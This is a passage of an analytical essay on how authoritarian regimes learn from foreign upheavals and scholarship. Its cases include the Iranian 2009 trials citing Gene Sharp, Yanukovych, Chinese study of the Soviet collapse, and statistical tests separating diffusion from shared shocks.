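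Before Marks did her research, the Ennahda case looked as strong as many that scholars count as learning. The timing was right, the threat was similar and the politicians obviously knew about Egypt. Negative findings like hers should lower confidence in cases that rest on timing and resemblance alone, including some of Hall's.

Contributors to the workshop did describe some learning by Arab regimes. Leenders described threatened rulers assembling policies from what their foreign contacts and their own past offered, and adapting them to local conditions. Regimes that already watched dissidents still had to learn how to infiltrate social media. Leaders could also compare how foreign governments reacted to repression in Egypt, Bahrain and Libya to judge how much violence they could get away with. Sean Yom found that the Arab monarchies had worked together more deliberately, sharing policies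 along with money and technical help. In all these accounts, the lessons came from events and allies. A technical text was perhaps most likely to help with social media, because the methods were new and police couldn't draw on decades of experience.

Jonathan Powell and Curtis Bell found that a coup in one country doesn't seem to prompt coups elsewhere, but that leaders who feel threatened often respond to it with preemptive repression. This suggests that leaders pay more attention to foreign coups than potential plotters do.

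### China, Central Asia and the last revolution

Rulers well outside the affected regions also reacted. *The perception of the Arab Spring in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan* (Dorr, 2018) summarizes two studies that compared China with Russia. Wilson (2009) found that the two governments understood the causes of the color revolutions in the same way but adopted different domestic policies to prevent one. Koesel and Bunce (2013), who also studied the Arab Spring, found that both governments saw the two waves as threats and responded with similar strategies that combined rhetoric with policies meant to keep protest from spreading.

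The disagreement may be partly about how closely the strategies are compared. Two governments that both tighten control of civic groups have similar strategies in broad outline but different ones in the detail of their regulations. On either reading, China was reacting to events, and fairly distant ones, since Kyrgyzstan was the only one of the four color-revolution countries on its border. The Chinese Communist Party had already studied the Soviet collapse at length, so its officials had earlier analysis to draw on. Rhetoric is the weaker half of this evidence, because a government that wants to restrict foreign-funded groups has reason to blame them for revolutions whether or not it believes the charge.

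Dorr compared what leaders in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan said between 2005 and 2015, and added interviews from fieldwork. The Kazakh government's words and conduct suggested that the Arab uprisings had changed how it thought about its security, even without widespread unrest at home. She found no such effect in Kyrgyzstan, and proposes that foreign uprisings matter less to the government of a country that has recently had its own revolution, as Kyrgyzstan did in 2005 and 2010. This fits Belarus, where the regime seems to have learned more from its own failure in 2006 than from a dossier on Kyiv. But Dorr compared only two countries, and a 2011 clash between police and striking oil workers in Kazakhstan could account for some of the change in its leaders' language.

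Mitchell (2011), in *Lessons for Authoritarians from the Arab Spring*, noted that after the color revolutions many governments restricted Western democracy organizations because they blamed these groups for the protests. But such organizations weren't strong in Egypt or Tunisia, where many young protesters were angry about jobs and corruption. The lesson governments had drawn from the color revolutions therefore didn't protect them against a revolt like the Arab Spring. He thought some governments had already drawn a new lesson, to provide better services and fight corruption without giving up any power. His commentary dates from July 2011, too early to see whether any of them would follow through.

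### Yanukovych's wrong lessons

Yanukovych is the clearest case of a leader who studied a past failure and still lost power later. He learned from his 2004 defeat to build a dominant party and shut out rival clans. Hall (2017) reports in *Learning from past experience* that he also improved his image, coerced the opposition, built up the security forces and groups loyal to him, and gathered power in a close circle that Ukrainians called "the family".

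On his first official visit to Russia, in March 2010, Ukrainian president Viktor Yanukovych openly praised the Russian model of stability, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. One of Hall's interviewees recalled that when advisers offered him examples from European states, he would often reply, "That's great, but what about Russia". During the Euromaidan, his government passed what Ukrainians called the dictatorship laws, a package copied from Belarus and Russia.

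Hall explains the failure with an idea from the political scientist Henry Hale, who describes politics in these countries as competition among networks of patrons and clients. In Belarus and Russia the networks form one pyramid with the president at the top, so officials and businessmen have no rival patron to turn to. Ukraine had several pyramids. Yanukovych put pressure on the others, a tactic that had strengthened the president in Russia. It weakened him because their leaders still had money and followers, and now had a reason to join the opposition.

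Ambrosio, who wrote the earlier definition of authoritarian learning with Hall, reaches a similar conclusion from a different comparison. When protests began in Ukraine in November 2013, Yanukovych made promises, used repression, handed out benefits, mobilized supporters and tried to divide his opponents. Those five strategies had preserved most Arab governments in 2011, but for Yanukovych they were ineffective at best and sometimes made things worse. Ambrosio argues that the strategies were similar, which could be true even if Yanukovych never studied the Arab world. Most rulers in his position would probably have thought of all five.

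Hindsight affects how one reads this evidence. If Yanukovych had survived the winter, the same measures would look like a successful lesson from 2004, and researchers would probably cite them next to the Belarusian arrests of 2010. Rulers who learn badly and fall are easy to notice, as are rulers who learn well and survive. To judge how much learning helps, researchers also need cases of leaders who paid little attention to foreign upheavals and survived anyway. Almazbek Atambayev, president of Kyrgyzstan from December 2011 to 2017, may be one if Dorr is right that the Arab Spring had little effect on his government's thinking.

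Among the leaders in these studies, Yanukovych is also the one a good published analysis would most plausibly have helped, because he misjudged how Ukraine differed from Russia, and no event abroad could have shown him that in time. Hale's book on patronal politics came out in 2015, a year after Yanukovych fled, but Hale and other scholars had been publishing on the color revolutions since 2005. Nothing in Hall's or Ambrosio's account suggests that anyone around Yanukovych took an interest in this work.

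## Official documents that show regimes reading foreign scholarship

On August 1, 2009, a deputy prosecutor told a revolutionary court in Tehran that plotters had carried out more than 100 of the 198 steps in an American scholar's manual for a "velvet revolution", a term that comes from the peaceful protests that ended communist rule in Czechoslovakia in 1989. Seven weeks earlier, Iran had held a presidential election, and officials declared that Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won a second term. Supporters of Mir Hossein Mousavi said the count was fraudulent, and hundreds of thousands of people marched. The government then put more than 100 of its critics on trial.

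Hall had to infer what officials had read from what interviewees told him. The Iranian prosecutors named foreign scholars in dated documents and sometimes quoted them closely enough for a reader to find the original. But they were addressing a courtroom that only state-controlled media could enter, and the works they cited may not be the ones the security services had studied.

### Gene Sharp and his list

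The scholar was Gene Sharp, then 81. According to NBC News' *Scholar's protest guide offered to Iranians*, he held a research position at Harvard for almost 30 years and in 1983 founded the Albert Einstein Institution, a Boston center for the study of nonviolent resistance. In *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, Sharp argues that every government depends on the cooperation of the people it rules, and that it loses its power if enough of them withdraw that cooperation with a careful strategy.

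Sharp wrote the book in 1993 at the request of U Tin Maung Win, an exiled Burmese democrat who edited a journal. Sharp didn't know Burma well, so he wrote a general analysis, which seemed to readers elsewhere to describe their own countries. The book has been translated into at least 34 more languages, according to the Albert Einstein Institution's *Important Achievements*.

An appendix lists 198 methods of nonviolent action that Sharp took from history: 54 forms of protest and persuasion, such as marches and vigils; 103 forms of noncooperation, such as strikes and boycotts; and 41 forms of intervention, such as sit-ins and parallel governments. He thought there were scores more, and he meant resisters to choose a few dozen that suited their strategy.

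### What the Iranian prosecutors cited

The prosecutors cited different material at each of the four hearings in August.

| Hearing | Main subject | Texts and models cited |
|---|---|---|
| August 1 | Reformist politicians, journalists and protesters | Sharp's list, a book by Robert Helvey, training manuals and films |
| August 8 | Plans by foreign governments | Western policy reports, without titles |
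| August 15 | Street violence | No texts, only events in Eastern Europe and the Caucasus |
| Fourth hearing | Two reformist parties | Internal party papers, works of political theory, social science in translation |

Helvey was a retired American army colonel and a former president of Sharp's institution. In the Iran Human Rights Documentation Center's *The Complete Text of the First Indictment Against Those Accused of Participating*, the prosecutor calls him a retired CIA officer and names and quotes his book *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict*. The quoted passage compares nonviolent struggle to a military campaign with different weapons, and the prosecutor inserted the words "meaning Velvet Revolution". Helvey was much less famous than Sharp, so the quotation is fairly good evidence that someone on the government's side had opened his book or had notes from it.

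The prosecutor also relied on an unnamed prisoner, whom he called a spy. The prisoner described manuals on Sharp's website in detail, including advice to stage protests as religious observance or in other forms that a government can't easily forbid. He also mentioned Farsi-narrated films about the Serbian revolution. The prosecutor listed foundations such as the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute, and the prisoner named Harvard's Berkman Center and Stanford's Hoover Institution. Most of this information was publicly available online.

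The closest match with a published text is in the Iran Human Rights Documentation Center's *The Complete Text of the Indictment of the Second Group of Accused* (2009). The prosecutor treated American public diplomacy as cover for a "soft coup" and quoted from what he called the West's security doctrines. He gave no title, but the wording closely follows the 2006 National Security Strategy. In that document, the White House promised sanctions that target oppressive rulers "while sparing the people", but in the prosecutor's version the boycotts are meant to divide the people from the government. Some of the difference may come from translation into Farsi and back, but the change in meaning is large for a translation error. It looks as if an official read the document and he or a colleague altered it to fit the charge.

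The claim about the 198 steps is much weaker evidence of reading, because it conflicts with the list. Only governments use 14 of the methods, such as trade embargoes and breaking off diplomatic relations. Another 44 are strikes and economic boycotts by private people and firms, and the prosecutors didn't describe a wave of either. Iranians would have had to use more than 70 per cent of the remaining 140 within seven weeks. Those 140 include skywriting, nonviolent air raids and what Sharp calls "protest disrobings". In June, Abbot and Kratovac (2009) reported in *Iran a new audience for US protest guidebook* that Sharp and other experts thought the protesters needed to use more than street marches.

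A generous reading of Sharp's list easily produces a high count, because it includes public speeches, slogans, banners, leaflets, newspapers, symbolic colors, singing, marches and motorcades, and any lively election campaign will include most of them. This makes the list nearly useless to a security service as a warning sign, since every election would match it. A prosecutor can use it much more easily, to present ordinary politics as obedience to a foreign plan. The figure also changed between accounts. *Do Iran’s hard-liners really believe ‘velvet revolution’ plot?* in the Christian Science Monitor reported 198 acts of protest, 100 of which followed Sharp's instructions, while the translated indictment refers to more than 100 of Sharp's 198 steps.

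The officials may also have learned about Sharp mostly from other people's attacks on him. The French writer Thierry Meyssan had written an article calling the Albert Einstein Institution's work nonviolence "according to the CIA". Common Dreams' *Sharp Attack Unwarranted* (2008) recounts that Meyssan held Sharp and his institution responsible for upheavals in Lithuania, Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine. In 2007 Hugo Chávez accused Venezuela's opposition of following Sharp, and in 2008 Iran released a fictionalized video in which Sharp and other Americans plotted a velvet revolution. So the Iranian government was using his name in public at least a year before the protests that officials linked to him.

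Some claims by Sharp's own institution support these critics' view. It lists opposition campaigns in five countries that used his book and quotes a leader of the Ukrainian group Pora who called it their "bible", though it also says that all the credit belongs to the activists. The agreement between the institution and the critics is weak evidence of the book's influence, because an institution that depends on donors and a government that wants to blame foreigners both have reason to exaggerate it. *Change Agent*, a critical essay on Sharp, likewise argues that the institution supported numerous color revolutions, though its author objects to the politics behind them.

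### A show trial as evidence

Human Rights Watch (2009) found that the defendants' lawyers hadn't seen the August 1 indictment before the hearing, and that it charged nobody with a specific violation of Iranian law. Mohammad Ali Abtahi, a former vice president, recited a confession after losing more than 36 pounds in custody, according to his wife. When a state television reporter asked another defendant, the journalist Mohammad Atrianfar, why his views had changed so much, he replied that a person who might not be alive the next day "can experience an evolution". Security officials warned the wives of three defendants against denying what their husbands said in court.

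These confessions show what the interrogators wanted on record, but they can't show that protesters followed Sharp. The choice of texts is consistent with the government using them as a pretext, because foreign books appear where it had to present speech as a crime. In the Iran Human Rights Documentation Center's *Complete text of public indictment of some of the accused* (2009), from August 15, the prosecutor accused the defendants of throwing stones and homemade grenades and cited no scholarship, which he had less need of to present those acts as crimes.

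The hard-liners may still have believed what they said. Evan Siegel, who translated the August 1 indictment, told the Christian Science Monitor that he thought its conspiracy theory reflected how these men really saw the world. He also said it was absurd to credit Sharp's institution, which had an annual budget of about $150,000, with toppling governments. The hard-liners could also have used a sincere belief as a pretext. If officials did believe in the plot, they had drawn a lesson from Sharp's work, but in doing so they failed to see how angry much of their own public was.

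Their suspicion also had some basis. Protesters were recommending Sharp's guide to one another online, and he said that people had downloaded the Farsi version thousands of times. Waging Nonviolence's *Gene Sharp's Message to Iranians* (2009) describes a center that published Farsi training material based on a Serbian curriculum. The center named none of its staff or funders but mentioned working with Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster. That same year, Sharp laughed at the idea that the CIA paid for his work and pointed to his office as a sign of how little money he had.

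At the fourth hearing, prosecutors read out what they said were minutes of a July 2008 meeting of the Participation Front, the main reformist party. In the Iran Human Rights Documentation Center's *Complete Text of the General Indictment of a Group of Accused*, the strategist Saeed Hajjarian refers to a "Gene Sharp" model that relies on pressure from below, and Mostafa Tajzadeh, a former deputy interior minister, favors an approach that includes it. The prosecutor stressed that these were party records from before the arrests, not confessions. If they are genuine, some of the opposition had paid attention to Sharp a year before the election. But the prosecution chose the excerpts, and nobody outside the government could compare them with the full minutes.

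In the same indictment, the prosecutor blamed the reformists' errors on a wide range of reading. Two books by the Iranian political scientist Hossein Bashiriyeh had supposedly shaped a party strategy paper. The prosecutor condemned visits by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the political theorist John Keane, whom he called a British agent. He also cited a book by Robert Putnam, an American scholar of civic life, that a defendant had wanted to use as a textbook. In one confession, a defendant warns that two-page analyses on university websites can change a reader's thinking despite being much shorter than books. In another, a defendant claims that 90 per cent of the party's central committee had never read the strategy paper they had signed. Interrogators may have wanted that line to make the leaders look foolish, but it is plausible, and people who sign a document have not necessarily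 read it.

### Did Sharp's work change the crackdown?

*From Dictatorship to Democracy* could be useful to a ruler. Sharp writes that if dictators take away the freedom of independent bodies such as unions, churches and student associations, the population will be relatively helpless. He also lists 17 weaknesses of dictatorships, including subordinates who are too frightened to report bad news. The August 1 indictment also discusses independent bodies at length, and the prisoner's account divides the plot's "executive arm" into women's, ethnic, human rights, labor, nongovernmental and student groups.

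But the Iranian government had been suppressing such groups for years, for reasons that didn't depend on Sharp. Iran's rulers had come to power in 1979 through mass marches and strikes, and the protesters in 2009 chanted slogans from that revolution. Some activists who attended confidential workshops in Dubai in 2005 had been arrested on their return, so the security services could question people who had received the training as well as read about it. Above all, the government's forces obeyed orders. A Georgian analyst told Abbot and Kratovac that a military mutiny had been crucial to his country's 2003 revolution, and that Iran's military had not rebelled.

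One passage in the August 1 indictment could describe a real lesson. The prosecutor said that governments usually recognize a velvet revolution only in its final stages, when it is likely to succeed. Officials who believed this would want to arrest organizers early, and the authorities seized Hajjarian on June 15, three days after the vote. But the prosecutor's examples were Georgia, Ukraine, Serbia and other countries where governments had fallen, which anyone could have learned about from newspapers, so the events probably mattered more than the books.

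An Iranian Intelligence Ministry planning paper from before June 2009 could settle whether the regime used foreign scholarship. It would have to describe a tactic from Sharp or Helvey that Iranians had not yet used, and propose a countermeasure that was missing from earlier plans. Police orders based on the paper would show that the regime acted on what it had read. The trial papers can't show this, because prosecutors wrote them after the crackdown had largely succeeded.

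### The Burmese junta and the case for openness

Burma's military rulers attacked *From Dictatorship to Democracy* long before Iran's government took an interest in Sharp. By his account, the junta denounced it heavily in 1995 and 1996, and the attacks reportedly continued in newspapers and on radio and television. As late as 2005, courts sentenced people to seven years in prison just for having a copy. Sharp and his institution have a stake in this account, but the acts they describe were public, so the junta's newspapers and court judgments could confirm or refute it.

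Sharp's book certainly changed what happened to people whom police caught with it, but that doesn't show that the junta learned better methods from it. The army shot large numbers of protesters in 1988 and refused to honor the opposition's election victory in 1990, both before Sharp wrote the book. The junta could have banned it knowing only that exiles were smuggling it in. Evidence of learning might be a military training document from the mid-1990s that used Sharp's reasoning to teach officers how to split a movement or avoid making martyrs.

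Later denunciations are no better evidence of learning. After the protests of 2020, Lukashenka said their organizers had followed a "classic American textbook" by Sharp. By then he had faced large protests in 2006 and 2010, and the KDB had kept a dossier on color revolutions for 15 years. The Albert Einstein Institution reports that Russia's upper house put it on an expanded list of undesirable foreign organizations in 2015, but that the government decided not to adopt the expanded list.

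Sharp knew that governments could read his work. He let people download his books for free, and a shorter introduction of his appeared legally in Farsi in Iran. In *From Dictatorship to Democracy* he argues that secrecy harms nonviolent movements. He writes that the political police will often find out the plans anyway, and that secrecy comes from fear and spreads it, which reduces the number of people who can take part. A movement that needs a large share of the population can't vet everyone who joins.

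That argument is mainly about a movement's own plans, but it also applies to general advice. If informers already tell the police when and where a march will start, a manual that recommends marches adds very little. The argument is weaker for tactics that work by surprise. An informer reports on one group, usually late, whereas police anywhere can read about a tactic in a free manual before anyone has tried it locally. Sharp could reply that most of his methods don't depend on surprise, since a general strike still hurts when the government knows the date. It would take statistical evidence to tell whether regimes have still gained more than movements from the spread of such knowledge, a question that bears on the falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns.

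The Iranian indictment of August 1 noted that the National Endowment for Democracy, a grant-making body that the US Congress funds, lists its donations on its website, and treated this openness as a way of appearing legitimate. If the organization had hidden its grants, officials would presumably have cited the secrecy against it.

Sharp was also defended by people who shared much of his accusers' distrust of the US government. Stephen Zunes, a professor at the University of San Francisco, organized the *Open Letter in Support of Gene Sharp and Strategic Nonviolent Action* (2008), whose signatories described themselves as longstanding opponents of American efforts to overthrow other governments.

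### "Extending Russia"

In 2019 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that does much of its work for the military, published *Extending Russia*, a study for the US Army. Its researchers rated economic, political and military measures that might strain Russia on their benefits, costs, risks and chance of success. One measure was to send Ukraine more weapons. The researchers thought this could make Russia's existing war in eastern Ukraine more expensive, but warned that it might provoke a much wider conflict in which Russia would have the advantage of being nearby.

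After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian officials and state media presented the study as proof that the United States had planned to use Ukraine against Russia, but said little about its warnings. RAND responded on its website that Russian entities had mischaracterized the research, and it directed readers to its own work on Russian propaganda.

The study came too late to have started either government's policy. Russia had already seized Crimea and sent forces into eastern Ukraine in 2014, and Washington had approved anti-tank missiles for Ukraine in 2017. In September 2022 a supposedly leaked RAND paper about an American plan to weaken Germany circulated online, and RAND called it a fake. Propagandists evidently don't need a real study, though a real one is more convincing because skeptical readers can look it up.

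The study could have mattered more seriously as information about its sponsor, which an analyst in Moscow might have read it for. Russia's general staff didn't need RAND to explain that weapons for Ukraine would hurt Russia, but it could have reasoned that the US Army was interested in the options because it had paid for a study of them. A good analyst would also know that armies commission studies of many things they never do. If the Kremlin gave the study too much weight, it may have overestimated the threat.

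A Russian intelligence or Security Council assessment written between the study's publication and the invasion could show this, if it judged American intentions to be more hostile than before and cited the study as a reason. The evidence would be stronger if the previous year's assessment were available for comparison. Speeches from 2022 show only how the government used the study to justify the war.

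### The Soviet collapse and a French historian

The Chinese Communist Party has perhaps studied another regime's fall more thoroughly than any other ruling party. For more than a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, party institutes and academies examined the causes, as the political scientist David Shambaugh describes in his 2008 book *China's Communist Party*. Some analysts first blamed Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, and Western subversion. Others came to emphasize older problems, such as a stagnant economy and a party that had lost touch with society.

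The clearest official evidence is a 2004 decision by the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee on strengthening the party's ability to govern. It warned members that the party's hold on power was neither innate nor permanent, and told them to learn from the successes and failures of ruling parties elsewhere. This is much better evidence than the Iranian indictments, because the party was instructing its own officials, not trying to convict defendants. The long run of research also fits the organizational account of learning.

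But most of what the party read was its own research on the Soviet collapse, and foreign scholarship was only one source for it. The party's conclusions also varied with its leader. Shambaugh described a party that had learned it must keep adapting. According to a leaked summary of remarks in December 2012, the new leader, Xi Jinping, blamed the collapse on wavering beliefs and on the party's loss of control over the army. The same research can support both views, so it can't by itself explain why the party moved toward tighter ideological control. Internal drafts would help if they showed a department dropping a planned reform because of a particular finding about the Soviet Union.

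The best-known case of a senior Chinese official recommending a foreign book is Wang Qishan's endorsement of Alexis de Tocqueville's *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). Wang told a meeting of scholars to read it on November 30, 2012, shortly after he took charge of the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency, and it became a bestseller in China. Tocqueville argued that the French Revolution came after a period of growing prosperity, and that the most dangerous moment for a bad government is usually when it starts to reform.

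The remark is unusually direct evidence of attention to foreign scholarship, since Wang chose the book himself and had no trial or crackdown to justify. But the remark probably didn't start the anti-corruption campaign. Hu Jintao, the outgoing leader, had told the party congress on November 8 that corruption could bring down the party and the state, and Xi repeated the warning to the Politburo nine days later. Wang may have read Tocqueville long before recommending him, so the book could still have influenced his thinking earlier.

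Officials could also use the text to support different policies. One who feared reform could quote the line about the dangerous moment, while one who wanted to punish corrupt colleagues could cite Tocqueville's account of how the French came to hate nobles who kept their privileges after they had stopped governing. A historian would need a record of Wang arguing over a specific measure to know which lesson he drew and whether he needed the book to draw it. For example, it would be good evidence that a foreign text had changed policy if minutes showed that he had supported making officials publish their assets, then turned against it because half-finished reforms had weakened the French monarchy.

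## Statistical tests for learning against shared shocks

Interviews and trial papers cover a handful of governments, often chosen because researchers already suspect learning. Statistical studies compare many regimes over many years, including regimes where little happened. They usually start from a cluster of neighboring autocracies that pass similar laws, or reorganize their armies in similar ways, within a few years of each other. We would expect such clusters if rulers copy one another, but also if a shared shock, such as a recession or a wave of protest, hits several governments at once.

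### Forty regimes and one law

Suppose some of 40 autocracies pass a law restricting civic groups. Protest breaks out in 20 of the 40, and 16 of those 20 have a neighbor that already has such a law. Of the 20 without protest, only 4 have such a neighbor. Rulers in this example respond only to protest. Whether or not a neighbor has the law, 75 per cent of the regimes that face protest pass it, against 25 per cent of those without protest.

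| | Neighbor has the law | Neighbor has no such law |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 12 of 16 adopt (75%) | 3 of 4 adopt (75%) |
| No protest | 1 of 4 adopts (25%) | 4 of 16 adopt (25%) |
| All regimes | 13 of 20 adopt (65%) | 7 of 20 adopt (35%) |

No regime in this example learned from a neighbor, but a researcher who looks only at the bottom row finds that regimes with restrictive neighbors adopt nearly twice as often, and may report a 30-point effect of learning. The gap arises because protest tends to be regional, so a regime that faces it often has a neighbor that faced it earlier and has already responded. The gap disappears when the researcher compares regimes within the same row.

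Controlling for the shock in this way works only if the researcher has measured it well, and autocracies hide protests. Suppose the database misses one protest in four and so lists 25 regimes as quiet. Eight of them would have a restrictive neighbor, and four of those eight would have passed the law. Of the 17 without such a neighbor, 4.75 on average would have passed it. The passage rates would be 50 per cent and 28 per cent, so most of the false effect would have come back, and it would look more trustworthy because the researcher had controlled for protest.

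Controls can also hide real learning. If a ruler adopts a harsh method from a neighboring country and the method provokes protest, then controlling for protest removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

Many studies also add fixed effects, which adjust for each country and each year. The country adjustment removes lasting differences, such as a Soviet past, and the year adjustment removes whatever affected the whole world that year. Neither removes a shock that hit one region in one year, as most of the relevant shocks did. The Orange Revolution, for example, frightened rulers in Minsk and Tashkent much more than rulers in Central Africa.

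### Economic crises and falling regimes

The most thorough study of shared shocks, *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (Houle, Kayser and Xiang 2014), examines democratization using data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004, about 5,500 country-years. It first shows that growth crises cluster among neighboring countries. About 8 per cent of autocracies were in a growth crisis when none of their neighbors was, compared with 41 per cent when some neighbors were and 68 per cent when all were. Droughts followed much the same pattern.

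Houle and colleagues then changed the measure of diffusion. Earlier studies mostly asked whether autocracies with democratic neighbors were more likely to democratize, no matter how long the neighbors had been democracies. On that measure, Mexico's transition in 2000 counts as evidence of diffusion from the United States, but this doesn't explain why it happened in 2000. Houle and colleagues instead counted recent changes among neighbors. The estimated effect was 0.645 for changes in the past year, 0.447 for the past two years and 0.196 for the past three. The first two estimates are barely statistically significant by a loose standard, and the third is not significant even by that standard.

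They argue that an economic crisis leaves a ruler unable to pay his supporters and police, so the regime breaks down, and that neighbors then influence what replaces it. In their data, an autocracy had a 7.8 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year, and having democratic neighbors didn't noticeably change that. But nearly 25 per cent of the autocracies that collapsed became democracies, and the chance of this rose to about 50 per cent if half of the neighbors had democratized in the previous year.

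A falling regime can also damage the economy, so an economic crisis may be a result of the breakdown. The study therefore used rainfall to isolate the effect of growth in 113 autocracies between 1960 and 2006. Politics can't cause a drought, so if dry years bring regimes down by slowing growth, the economy is affecting the regime. Low growth still predicted breakdown. The researchers concede that rainfall tracks farming much better than industry, so this evidence is strongest for poor agricultural countries.

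The published version, *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), adds international political shocks to the economic ones. One such shock was the Soviet decision to stop propping up communist governments in Eastern Europe. Those governments all lost their protector at once, so they might have fallen at around the same time even if protesters in one country had not watched those in another on television. Seva Gunitsky's *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) makes a similar case for the whole twentieth century, attributing waves of democracy, fascism and communism to sudden shifts of power among the leading states.

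These results make it less likely that any given cluster of regime changes comes from imitation, but they provide much less evidence about what rulers learn. Houle and colleagues point out that when a neighboring regime falls, crowds learn that a regime like theirs can be beaten, and the ruler learns what his neighbor did wrong. If the two lessons roughly cancel out, the data will show no effect of a neighbor's fall on the survival of other regimes. A null result on breakdowns is therefore about as consistent with a lot of authoritarian learning as with none.

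### Coups and divided armies

Results in this field depend heavily on researchers' early choices, such as which countries count as neighbors, how long an influence takes to travel, and what to control for. To address this, Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, ran nearly 1.2 million models with different combinations of these choices and examined the whole spread of estimates. A result that appears in only a few combinations probably comes from the choices. The evidence for coup contagion did badly on this test, while political events that involve mass participation, such as protests, did spread between countries. They argue that the mechanisms that spread mass events are unlikely to carry over to violence by a small elite.

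A run of coups, mostly in Africa, revived the debate over coup contagion. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), the political scientist Naunihal Singh counted six successful coups and three failed attempts within twelve months, and attributed them to coincidence among countries already prone to coups. Powell (2023), in *Revisiting Coup Contagion*, likewise wrote that serious tests had found little evidence of contagion. He has since changed his view. Ben Hammou (2025) announced a joint study with him called *Following the Free Officers*, after the Egyptian officers who seized power in 1952. In an article carried by Qiraat African, the two write that they have "come to a different conclusion" from the skeptics. The question is open again, though the results from 1.2 million models are still substantial evidence against contagion.

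There is evidence that rulers' methods of guarding against coups spread between countries, which is a separate question from whether coups themselves spread. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, by Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, studies counterbalancing, a form of coup-proofing in which a ruler splits his forces into rival organizations. It measures counterbalancing as the effective number of ground forces, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of manpower. A country with a single army scores 1. A country with 60 per cent of its troops in the army and 40 per cent in a presidential guard scores 1 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9. If the guard has only 10 per cent, the score is about 1.2.

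They used a spatial model, the standard tool for detecting influence between countries. In simplified form it is

$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + \rho\, W y_{t-1} + X_t\beta + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is each country's score, $X$ holds the control variables and $W$ is a table of weights that states how closely each pair of countries is connected. $Wy$ is then the average score of a country's peers, with closer peers counting for more, and $\rho$ measures how strongly a country follows them. If $\rho$ were 0.1, a rise of one in the peers' average would raise the country's own score by 0.1 in the next year. The estimate for $\phi$, the pull of the country's own past, is about 0.74, so if the peers stayed at their new level the effect would eventually build up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.74), or nearly 0.4.

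Whether a test finds an effect depends on which countries are treated as peers. Using data on 145 states from 1976 to 2005, Böhmelt and colleagues tested whether non-democracies follow other non-democracies, and whether countries that have had coups follow others that have had them, especially at around the same time. They found an effect only among countries with a shared experience of coups, which makes sense if rulers seek advice from people who have had the same problem.

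The result may instead reflect rulers reacting to their own coups. The peer score is zero for any country that has never had a coup. About 30 per cent of the country-years in the data have peers, and their typical score, calculated from the published averages, is roughly 1.7. A country that suffers its first coup therefore jumps from zero to somewhere near 1.7, and its ruler may well split the army because of that coup, whatever other rulers are doing. The study's listed controls include wars, income, population and political instability, but not the country's own recent coups. The researchers did run models that allow for countries selecting themselves into the peer group, which helps if dividing an army makes coups likelier, but that is a different problem from a ruler reacting to his own country's coup.

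Roman-Gabriel Olar's *Do They Know Something We Don't?* (2019) applies the same kind of model to repression and concludes that autocracies adjust their level of repression to that of other autocracies with similar institutions. *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion* (Goldring and Greitens 2019) examines regime breakdown and again finds that similarity matters more than distance. But similar regimes have similar weak points. Two military governments that live off copper exports will cut spending, face strikes and arrest union leaders in the same year when the copper price falls, and in a model that connects them by regime type, this will look like one following the other. Regime type is a more realistic guide than geography to which governments rulers watch, but using it does not separate learning from shared shocks.

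### Timing and the copying of success

Timing can help separate learning from shared shocks when control variables can't. Learning takes time, and a government can't learn from a law its neighbor hasn't passed yet, whereas a shared shock can affect both governments at once. Researchers can therefore test whether a law the neighbor will pass next year predicts a government's behavior this year. If it does so as well as a law the neighbor passed last year, some common pressure is probably driving both governments.

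The timing of the Arab Spring is unusually good for this purpose. Justus Bamert, Fabrizio Gilardi and Fabio Wasserfallen (2015) followed 20 countries in the Middle East and North Africa for 14 weeks and compared every pair to see whether protest in one country came after protest in the other. Within a week, the odds that a protest would be imitated were about ten times higher if the ruler had fallen. The ratio was seven over two weeks, four over three weeks and about two after that.

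Hosni Mubarak resigned in Egypt on February 11, and protests followed in Bahrain and Iran on February 14, Libya on February 16 and Morocco on February 20. Economic grievances and rising food prices were common across the region, but they do not easily explain why protests began right after a ruler fell in another country. Similarity between the countries made no clear difference, as Weyland's account predicts for people who draw conclusions from a vivid event.

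In this data, only the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt count as having fallen. The study has 1,046 observations, but its result depends on those two cases, which happened within a month of each other, so a different explanation for those few weeks would account for nearly all of it. Researchers also disagree about whether protests generally spread across borders. *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization* reports that Dawn Brancati and Adrián Lucardi found no support for such spread among pro-democracy protests, while Miller and colleagues found that mass events do spread. Perhaps protests spread in a few famous waves and seldom otherwise, in which case a study of one wave and a study of all protests would both be right.

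Separating successes from failures is also useful outside the study of protest. A shared shock gives a government a reason to act, but no special reason to choose a policy that worked abroad over one that failed. Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter, who study how American states copy each other's policies, argue that a preference for what worked elsewhere is convincing evidence of learning. Volden had already found this preference in children's health insurance, where states can count how many children gained coverage.

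Autocrats have no outcome as clear to count. Imagine that ten governments ban foreign funding for civic groups and eight of them see no uprising in the next three years. If eight in ten governments without a ban also see no uprising, the ban achieved nothing, and a government that copies it because it seemed to work has learned something false. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Governments in the worst trouble tend to use the harshest measures, so those measures will seem to fail more often than mild ones, even if they work. Researchers have to decide what counts as success before they can test whether rulers copied it, and rulers may define success differently.

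Rulers can also respond to a failure abroad without copying anything. Nathan Danneman and Emily Ritter (2014) found that governments violate human rights more when civil war becomes more common nearby, and they argue that these governments want to avoid their neighbors' fate. This is a more direct test of what rulers do than most of the work on waves of democracy. It fits the earlier case studies, in which a regime's fall abroad alarmed governments that hadn't yet faced much unrest. But refugees, weapons and fighters also cross borders, so some of the repression may be a response to a threat that had already arrived.

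### Foreign-agent laws and restrictions on civic groups

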